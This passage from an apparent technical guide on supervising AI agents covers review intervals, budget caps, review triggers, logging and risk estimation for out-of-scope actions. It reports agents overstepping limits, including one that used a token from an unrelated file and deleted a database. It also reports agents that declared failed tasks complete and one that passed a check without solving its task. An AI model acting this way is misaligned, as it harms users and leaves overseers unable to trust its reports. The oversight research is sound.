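Imperfect review also affects when the first review should come. In Kaio and Osaki's model, the wait before the first inspection is longer than the interval between later ones, because the equipment starts out working, whereas equipment that has passed an inspection may have a fault the inspector missed. This advice doesn't suit agents well, because an agent that misreads its instructions goes wrong at the first step. An early review of the agent's plan is usually worthwhile.

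Long records make faults harder to find. In 2.4 hours, an agent that takes 24 seconds per step leaves a record of 360 steps, and a 15-minute review allows two and a half seconds for each. The reviewer could take longer, but then c also depends on T. If a review costs a fixed amount c₀ for getting oriented, plus r for each hour of agent work, the total becomes

c₀/T + r + λLT/2

The cost of reading the record of a given amount of work, r, is the same however often reviews happen. Saving up the work for one long review therefore saves only the repeated cost of getting oriented, c₀, so only c₀ belongs in the formula for T*. If $10 of the $30 goes on getting oriented and the rest on reading, the best interval falls from 2.4 to 1.4 hours.

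Published research is little help in estimating b. Bhati describes SWE-chat, a set of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which users corrected, interrupted or otherwise pushed back on the agent in 44% of turns. That figure shows that users often object to what agents do, but it doesn't measure how many faults they miss. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports an example from David Loker of the code-review company CodeRabbit. An AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's system. The code might have passed a quick review and would have taken down the database. An overseer who wants a figure for b has to measure it, for instance by planting known faults in records and counting how many the reviewers find.

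The harness can make the record easier to review by listing every effect outside the agent's workspace, such as messages sent, files deleted and money spent, along with any attempts the harness blocked. The reviewer should read this list before the agent's summary, which can be misleading. In the system of Nijkamp and colleagues, each level of the hierarchy reads only a short summary of the level below, but every number in a summary is labeled with its source file. Each level passes alarms and decisions to end an experiment up in full, because they might be lost in a summary.

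Another model can read the whole record. Nijkamp and colleagues had a separate AI session, with no access to the earlier conversation, review plans and evidence before major experiments and claims. Its 30 reviews produced seven critical findings. One was that the agent under test could pass an automatic check without solving the task. But Bhati asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. Copies of the same model also tend to share errors. An AI reviewer can help a person decide where to look, but it should not be the only one to approve an irreversible action.

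### How people supervise agents in practice

Most stretches of agent work are far shorter than 2.4 hours. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, the median turn lasted 45 seconds, as mentioned earlier. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. When someone works with an agent interactively, the end of a turn is the natural checkpoint, and the interval formula applies to the unreviewed work that builds up over many turns.

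By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. The most common reason for an interruption, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, which fits this conclusion well. However, experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions whatever the method of oversight.

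Approval fatigue could also explain the rise in automatic approval. If an agent acts out of scope once in a thousand steps, a person who approves every step reads 999 harmless requests for each harmful one. At five seconds per request, that takes 83 minutes, and people may well stop reading the requests or switch them off. If a person approves only the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible, a thousand steps produce eight requests, and each is more likely to deserve attention.

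The direct evidence for fatigue is anecdotal. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of power users feel mentally fried from supervising several fast-moving agents at once. Neither account includes an error rate. Anthropic's data show how often people turn approval off, but not how carefully they read approval requests.

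Human involvement is also lower on more complex tasks. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. It argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action, because they would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but the number of approvals that long tasks would require supports it. The argument does not extend to irreversible actions, because a user who was watching and ready to interrupt would have been too late in the PocketOS case.

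### What should trigger a review

A budget triggers a review after a set amount of time or number of steps. An overseer can also schedule reviews at milestones, have the harness trigger one when something unusual happens, or let the agent request one.

| Trigger | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time or steps | Every 2.4 hours or 360 steps | Happens even if nothing seems wrong | May come when there is little to judge |
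| Milestone | Before a software release | The reviewer can check a finished piece of work | The agent may take very long to reach it |
| Event | A blocked attempt to delete data | Directs attention to likely trouble | Misses anything the detector doesn't recognize |
| The agent's question | "Which of these two designs do you want?" | Uses what the agent knows about its own uncertainty | An agent that is confidently wrong won't ask |

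Milestones suit work with clear stages. Johnston and colleagues found that the first request in a Codex conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work, because people tend to ask for the bulk of the work first and refinements later. For many users, the best milestone is therefore the end of that first large piece of work. Nijkamp and colleagues scheduled reviews before compute-intensive experiments and claims about results, when a correction could still save computation or prevent a false conclusion.

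To set event triggers, the overseer has to know the warning signs in advance. Repeated failure of the official procedure, mentioned earlier, is a good candidate. In the PocketOS case, a credential error followed by the use of a token from an unrelated file would have been a strong signal. But an alert can't prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds unless the harness also holds the action until a person responds.

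Agents already ask for help fairly often. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. In 35% of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, in 12% it asked for missing credentials or access, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. These figures don't show that it asked at the right moments. The agent at PocketOS had the kind of credential problem that often leads Claude Code to ask, but it searched for a token instead.

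Frequent questions can also exhaust the reviewer. Nijkamp and colleagues saved the overseer's answers as standing decisions, which the agent read each time it resumed, so it could continue without asking again. The agent escalated only 25 times in ten days. But one answer can authorize many later actions in circumstances the overseer never considered. A standing decision should therefore name the actions it covers and expire at a set time, like a budget.

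The triggers work best together. In the earlier 120-step coding job, a review at step 60 would come before the agent had made any edits, while one at step 100 would cover the complete change just before its release. The release could carry a risk of nearly 6%, and if the step-100 review prevents 80% of that, about 1.2% remains. The operator can require approval for each irreversible release command, let the agent ask questions at any point, and keep the 120-step cap for runs that never reach the release.

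## Testing whether a budget works

A budget can fail because it does not stop the run, or because it stops the run without making the work any safer. An overseer can check in an afternoon whether the budget stops the run. Checking whether it reduces harm requires a good log and many more runs, and no published evaluation has yet recorded everything needed.

### Checking the stop

This test can use a simple script in place of an AI model. The script should try everything that might let work continue past the cap, such as repeatedly requesting tool calls, leaving a background process writing to a file, starting a sub-agent and trying to edit the limit. Once the cap is reached, the tester checks whether anything is still changing.

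Product documentation suggests further cases to test. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* covers one in the company's toolkit for building agents. If a message from the application is still waiting when a running agent reaches its turn limit, the toolkit starts a new turn for that message and restarts the count. An agent with a 30-turn cap could therefore take 60 turns. Before version 2.1.217, the toolkit's spending cap did not stop background sub-agents, so the overseer should repeat the test whenever the harness changes.

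### What the log must hold

A pass or fail for each run is not enough to judge a budget. This is an invented entry with the necessary information:

| Field | Entry for one run |
|---|---|
| Unit and original cap | Model turns, 50 |
| Did the agent know the cap? | No |
| Could the agent finish within the rules? | Yes |
| Out-of-scope attempts | Blocked at turns 31 and 33, none completed |
| Attempts to stop | None |
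| Extensions | 25 turns, granted at turn 50 by the project lead because a test server was slow |
| How the run ended | The agent declared the task complete at turn 68 |
| Result | Reviewer accepted the work |

Bouke recommends logging one row per step so that an analyst can see when each attempt happened. The log should also identify runs that share a task or an environment, because those runs may go wrong together.

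Existing tools record much of this. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, Inspect stores which limit ended a run, how many turns the run took, and who changed a limit midway and when. If a limit changed, the run's entry gives the new value, so the original has to come from the configuration. Inspect can also record a "limit" when an approver ended the run, even though the budget had not run out.

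Anthropic's toolkit has separate codes for running out of turns and running out of money, but a single "success" code for any normal finish. An agent that finishes by explaining that the task is impossible would presumably get the "success" code too, so the operator has to label safe stops separately.

For older logs without such codes, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes infrastructure for large-scale agent evaluations, gives two signs that a run probably hit its limit. Either the run used about 95% or more of the allowed time, or the agent said in its last message that it would take an action but never took it.

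### Why exhaustion is not failure

If the log counts running out of budget as failure, an overseer may blame the model for a limit that somebody else set. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 combinations of model and harness on simulated office tasks. It found that 91.5% of failures ended at one of the harness's limits and only 5.5% were wrong conclusions. The limits were tight, since an agent could make only two more tool calls than the minimum.

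One of those limits capped the length of each response, and it seems to have caused most of a drop in success that looked like trouble handling long lists of tools. Under the original cap, showing the agent 128 tools instead of eight lowered the success rate of the six worst-affected combinations by 43.7 percentage points. When the researchers allowed responses 16 times as long, the drop shrank to 2.7 points.

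Other agents fail with plenty of budget left. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where coding agents build on their own earlier work, only 12% of failed stages came within five minutes of the time limit. In 52% of failed stages, the agent reported the stage as complete and mentioned no problem. In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, a strong agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed success at the end of 64 of them, while a much smaller model reached its 100-step cap 147 times.

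Fifteen of those 147 runs had nonetheless done the task correctly. Similarly, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 11.8% of the runs that timed out and were graded had passed. The log therefore needs separate fields for how a run ended and whether it did the task correctly.

### Estimating risk when some runs hit the cap

Risk is also harder to estimate when runs exhaust their budgets. If a run reaches its cap without going out of scope, nobody knows whether it would have done so later. Statisticians call this censoring, and it also occurs in medical research when a study ends while some patients are still healthy.

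Suppose an overseer has ten runs. Five, chosen at random, had a cap of 20 steps and the other five had 40, and the agent did not know about either cap. The standard method, the Aalen–Johansen estimator, has two stages, which Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, explain with cancer data. The first calculates the chance S(t) that a run lasts beyond step t:

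S(t) = S(t−1) × (1 − yₜ/nₜ)

Here nₜ is the number of runs under way just before step t, yₜ is the number that end at that step for any reason except the cap, and S(0) is 1. The second stage adds up the risk of an out-of-scope action, where xₜ is the number of runs that go out of scope at step t:

F(K) = sum of S(t−1) × xₜ/nₜ over steps 1 to K

| Step | Runs under way | What happened | Chance of lasting until then | Added risk |
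|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 1 completed | 100% | |
| 12 | 9 | 1 completed | 90% | |
| 15 | 8 | 1 went out of scope | 80% | 80% × 1/8 = 10% |
| 18 | 7 | 1 stopped safely | 70% | |
| 20 | 6 | 3 reached the 20-step cap | 60% | |
| 25 | 3 | 1 completed | 60% | |
| 30 | 2 | 1 went out of scope | 40% | 40% × 1/2 = 20% |
| 40 | 1 | 1 reached the 40-step cap | 20% | |

The estimated risk over 40 steps is 30%. The three runs that reach the 20-step cap are removed from the table without lowering the estimated chance of lasting, because the cap, not the agent, ended them. After step 20, the three remaining runs represent all six in the estimate.

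Two of the ten runs went out of scope, a simple rate of 20%. That is too low, because it counts the three runs stopped at step 20 as if they would have stayed in scope until step 40.

Another common method, Kaplan–Meier, gives 1 − (7/8 × 1/2), or 56%. It also treats completed runs as censored, as if an agent that had finished its task could still go out of scope later. The size of this error depends on the order of events. *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (Espuny-Pujol, 2026) gives an example in which 30 of 100 patients relapse and 40 die without relapsing. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the risk of relapse is 50% if the deaths come first, but the correct 30% if the relapses come first. Agents may well resemble the first case, finishing easy tasks early and going out of scope later on impossible ones.

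If every run has the same cap and nothing else cuts runs short, simple counting gives the right answer, as *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (2019) notes for clinical trials. The estimator is useful for combining runs with different caps.

Treating runs that hit the cap as censored, meaning that they were cut off before their outcome was known, works only if the cap does not depend on how the run is going. A token cap breaks this condition when the analysis measures run length in steps, because an agent that keeps rereading files reaches the cap in fewer steps and may also be in trouble. Extensions also break it if approvers grant them only to promising runs. If a reviewer ends a suspicious run, the analyst should count that as a separate kind of ending, not as censoring.

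### What 102 evaluations recorded

Bogdanov and colleagues estimated hazards at each step from 84,540 runs, so the method works at scale, but they tracked only one kind of event. Bouke checked whether published evaluations recorded enough data to track several kinds.

The audit covered 102 evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 in which an agent took more than one step. Bouke searched research papers, conference proceedings and developers' publications until two rounds in a row found nothing new.

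Of the 102 evaluations, 79 did not distinguish budget exhaustion from failure, and 90 did not state whether the agent knew its budget. Only 26 counted safe stopping as a separate outcome. The evaluations used 17 different units, and none released everything needed for the competing-hazards model.

The exact counts are less reliable than the overall pattern. One person did the first round of coding. A second person independently coded 30 of the evaluations and agreed with the first on the budget's unit only half the time, and on yes-or-no questions, such as whether budget exhaustion was treated separately, about three quarters of the time. Bouke then rechecked 50 evaluations against the original material, including all those with released step-by-step records. The other 52 had only one coder.

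Silence counted as "no" on the question about exhaustion, so some of the 79 may have had the information but not published it. Counting every unclear answer as "yes" raises the number with safe stopping from 26 to 38, which is still a minority. Bouke also chose the questions to suit Bouke's own model. Even so, an overseer cannot find a trustworthy figure for risk per step in this literature.

The closest match was the 840-run study by Xu and Wu (2026), since retitled *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*. Xu and Wu released step-by-step records, hid the caps from the agents and logged budget exhaustion separately, but they did not count stopping as an outcome.

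### The experiment that is missing

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the right design. In 5,835 runs, small open models repaired short programs, with or without an enforced token cap and with or without being told about it. The main comparison had 544 runs per condition.

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% |
| Cap, nothing said | 53.5% |
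| Cap, plus an irrelevant sentence | 60.7% |
| Cap, plus a sentence stating the cap | 57.9% |

Any test of whether it helps to tell an agent about its cap needs a placebo, such as an irrelevant sentence. The agent did 4.4 points better when told about its cap than with no added sentence, but it did slightly better still when told only that the program was part of a batch, and that last difference could be chance.

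The experiment can't show whether caps reduce harm, because the agents could only submit programs. The cap was also very tight, allowing roughly two attempts.

A safety version would use realistic tasks, each in a feasible form and an impossible one, for example with a necessary file removed. The environment would contain decoys, such as an exposed password to a fake production database, so that an out-of-scope action could succeed without hurting anyone. Researchers would compare caps of 25, 50 and 100 steps with a 400-step cap that runs rarely reach. They would tell half of the agents their cap and give the other half an irrelevant sentence instead.

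At the cap, a person would review half the runs and decide whether each one continues. The others would pause for the same length of time and then continue automatically. The researchers would follow every task to its end, or to 400 steps in total.

One set of 400-step runs can provide the results for hidden caps of 25, 50 and 100 steps. Bouke suggests testing such predictions at a budget that wasn't used to make them.

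The most informative result would be the number of out-of-scope actions per 100 completed tasks. The next table shows this number, calculated from the hazards in the earlier invented examples.

| Cap | All tasks possible | One task in ten impossible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| 100 steps | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| 50 steps | 2.5 | 6.4 |

If the ratio is the same under every cap, as in the middle column, the caps only shorten the work. If the ratio falls, the cap makes the work safer, in this case by ending runs that could never succeed.

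The automatic continuations provide a second test. If an undisclosed cap only ends runs early, continuing them should return total risk to its uncapped level. If total risk is lower when a person reviews the work, the review caused the reduction.

To test the effect of telling agents their budget, the researchers should compare the last few steps before the cap with those in the placebo runs. More out-of-scope actions would be evidence of rushing, and more safe stops would be a reason to tell agents their budget.

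### How many runs it would take

A short series of clean runs is weak evidence that an agent stays in scope. If none of n independent runs goes out of scope, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For each of Xu and Wu's groups of 84 clean runs, that limit is 3.5%. In only 30 of their runs, the agent learned that the forbidden tool counted toward its target while it could still use the tool. The limit for 30 clean runs is 9.5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 clean runs.

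Comparing two conditions takes far more. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose a disclosed cap doubles the risk from 1% to 2%. Then n is 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs per condition. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, n would be about 23,500.

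The experiment needs far fewer runs with impossible tasks, because more goes wrong on them. In the earlier example, the risk on an impossible task is 32% with a 100-step cap and 20% with a 50-step cap, and about 206 runs per condition would detect that difference, though real rates may be much lower. Researchers should therefore include many impossible tasks, report them separately, and weight the results to match the mix of tasks an overseer actually has.

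Human review adds the most labor. If reviewing impossible tasks at step 50 prevents half of the later out-of-scope actions, the risk over 100 steps falls from 32% to 26%. Detecting that difference takes about 890 runs per condition. Roughly 540 of the runs in the review condition would reach step 50, and reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 135 hours.

All these figures assume independent runs. Running one task eight times gives less information than running eight different tasks once each, so the researchers should favor adding tasks over repeating them.

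### Signs of a badly set budget

Most overseers will never run such an experiment, but they can watch for warning signs in their own logs.

If many runs end at the cap, the overseer can rerun a sample with twice the budget to find out whether the cap is too small or the agent is stuck. If most of the rerun tasks finish, the overseer can raise the cap, provided the risk tolerance allows it. When Lai and colleagues doubled the cap for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model still ran out of steps on 44.1% of tasks because it used the extra steps to reread files and repeat commands. An agent like that needs better tools, easier tasks or a replacement.

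If no run comes near the cap, the overseer can usually lower it to just above the longest successful runs. This limits the damage from a rare runaway agent while cutting off almost no useful work.

Sometimes the agent's edits and external actions bunch up just before the limit. An agent that knows its budget may be rushing, but many jobs end with a burst of changes anyway. To tell the difference, the overseer should look at runs that finished with plenty of budget left. If those also end with a burst, the pattern comes from the job. If they don't, the overseer can hide the limit until the last few steps, start the wrap-up earlier, or have the harness run the checks an agent might skip.

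If approvers grant nearly every extension, the overseer should count the extra steps as part of the budget. If the extra steps usually lead to good work, the original cap was too low. If approvals arrive within seconds, nobody is reading the work, and the approver should have to give a reason. A comment in Anthropic's sample code advises developers to resume with a higher limit when an agent runs out of turns, but doing this automatically would remove the cap.

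If reviews never change anything, the agent may be doing well or the reviewers may be missing its mistakes. Suppose 2% of reviews cover work with a fault and reviewers find 80% of faults, so 1.6% of reviews should lead to a change. The chance of seeing no changes would then be 45% over 50 reviews, but less than 1% over 300.

Planting ten known faults gives a quicker answer. A reviewer who normally finds 80% of faults has less than a 1% chance of finding four or fewer of the ten. If the reviewers find most of them, the overseer can lengthen the interval between reviews. If the reviewers miss most, they need more time, a clearer record or a colleague who knows the system better.
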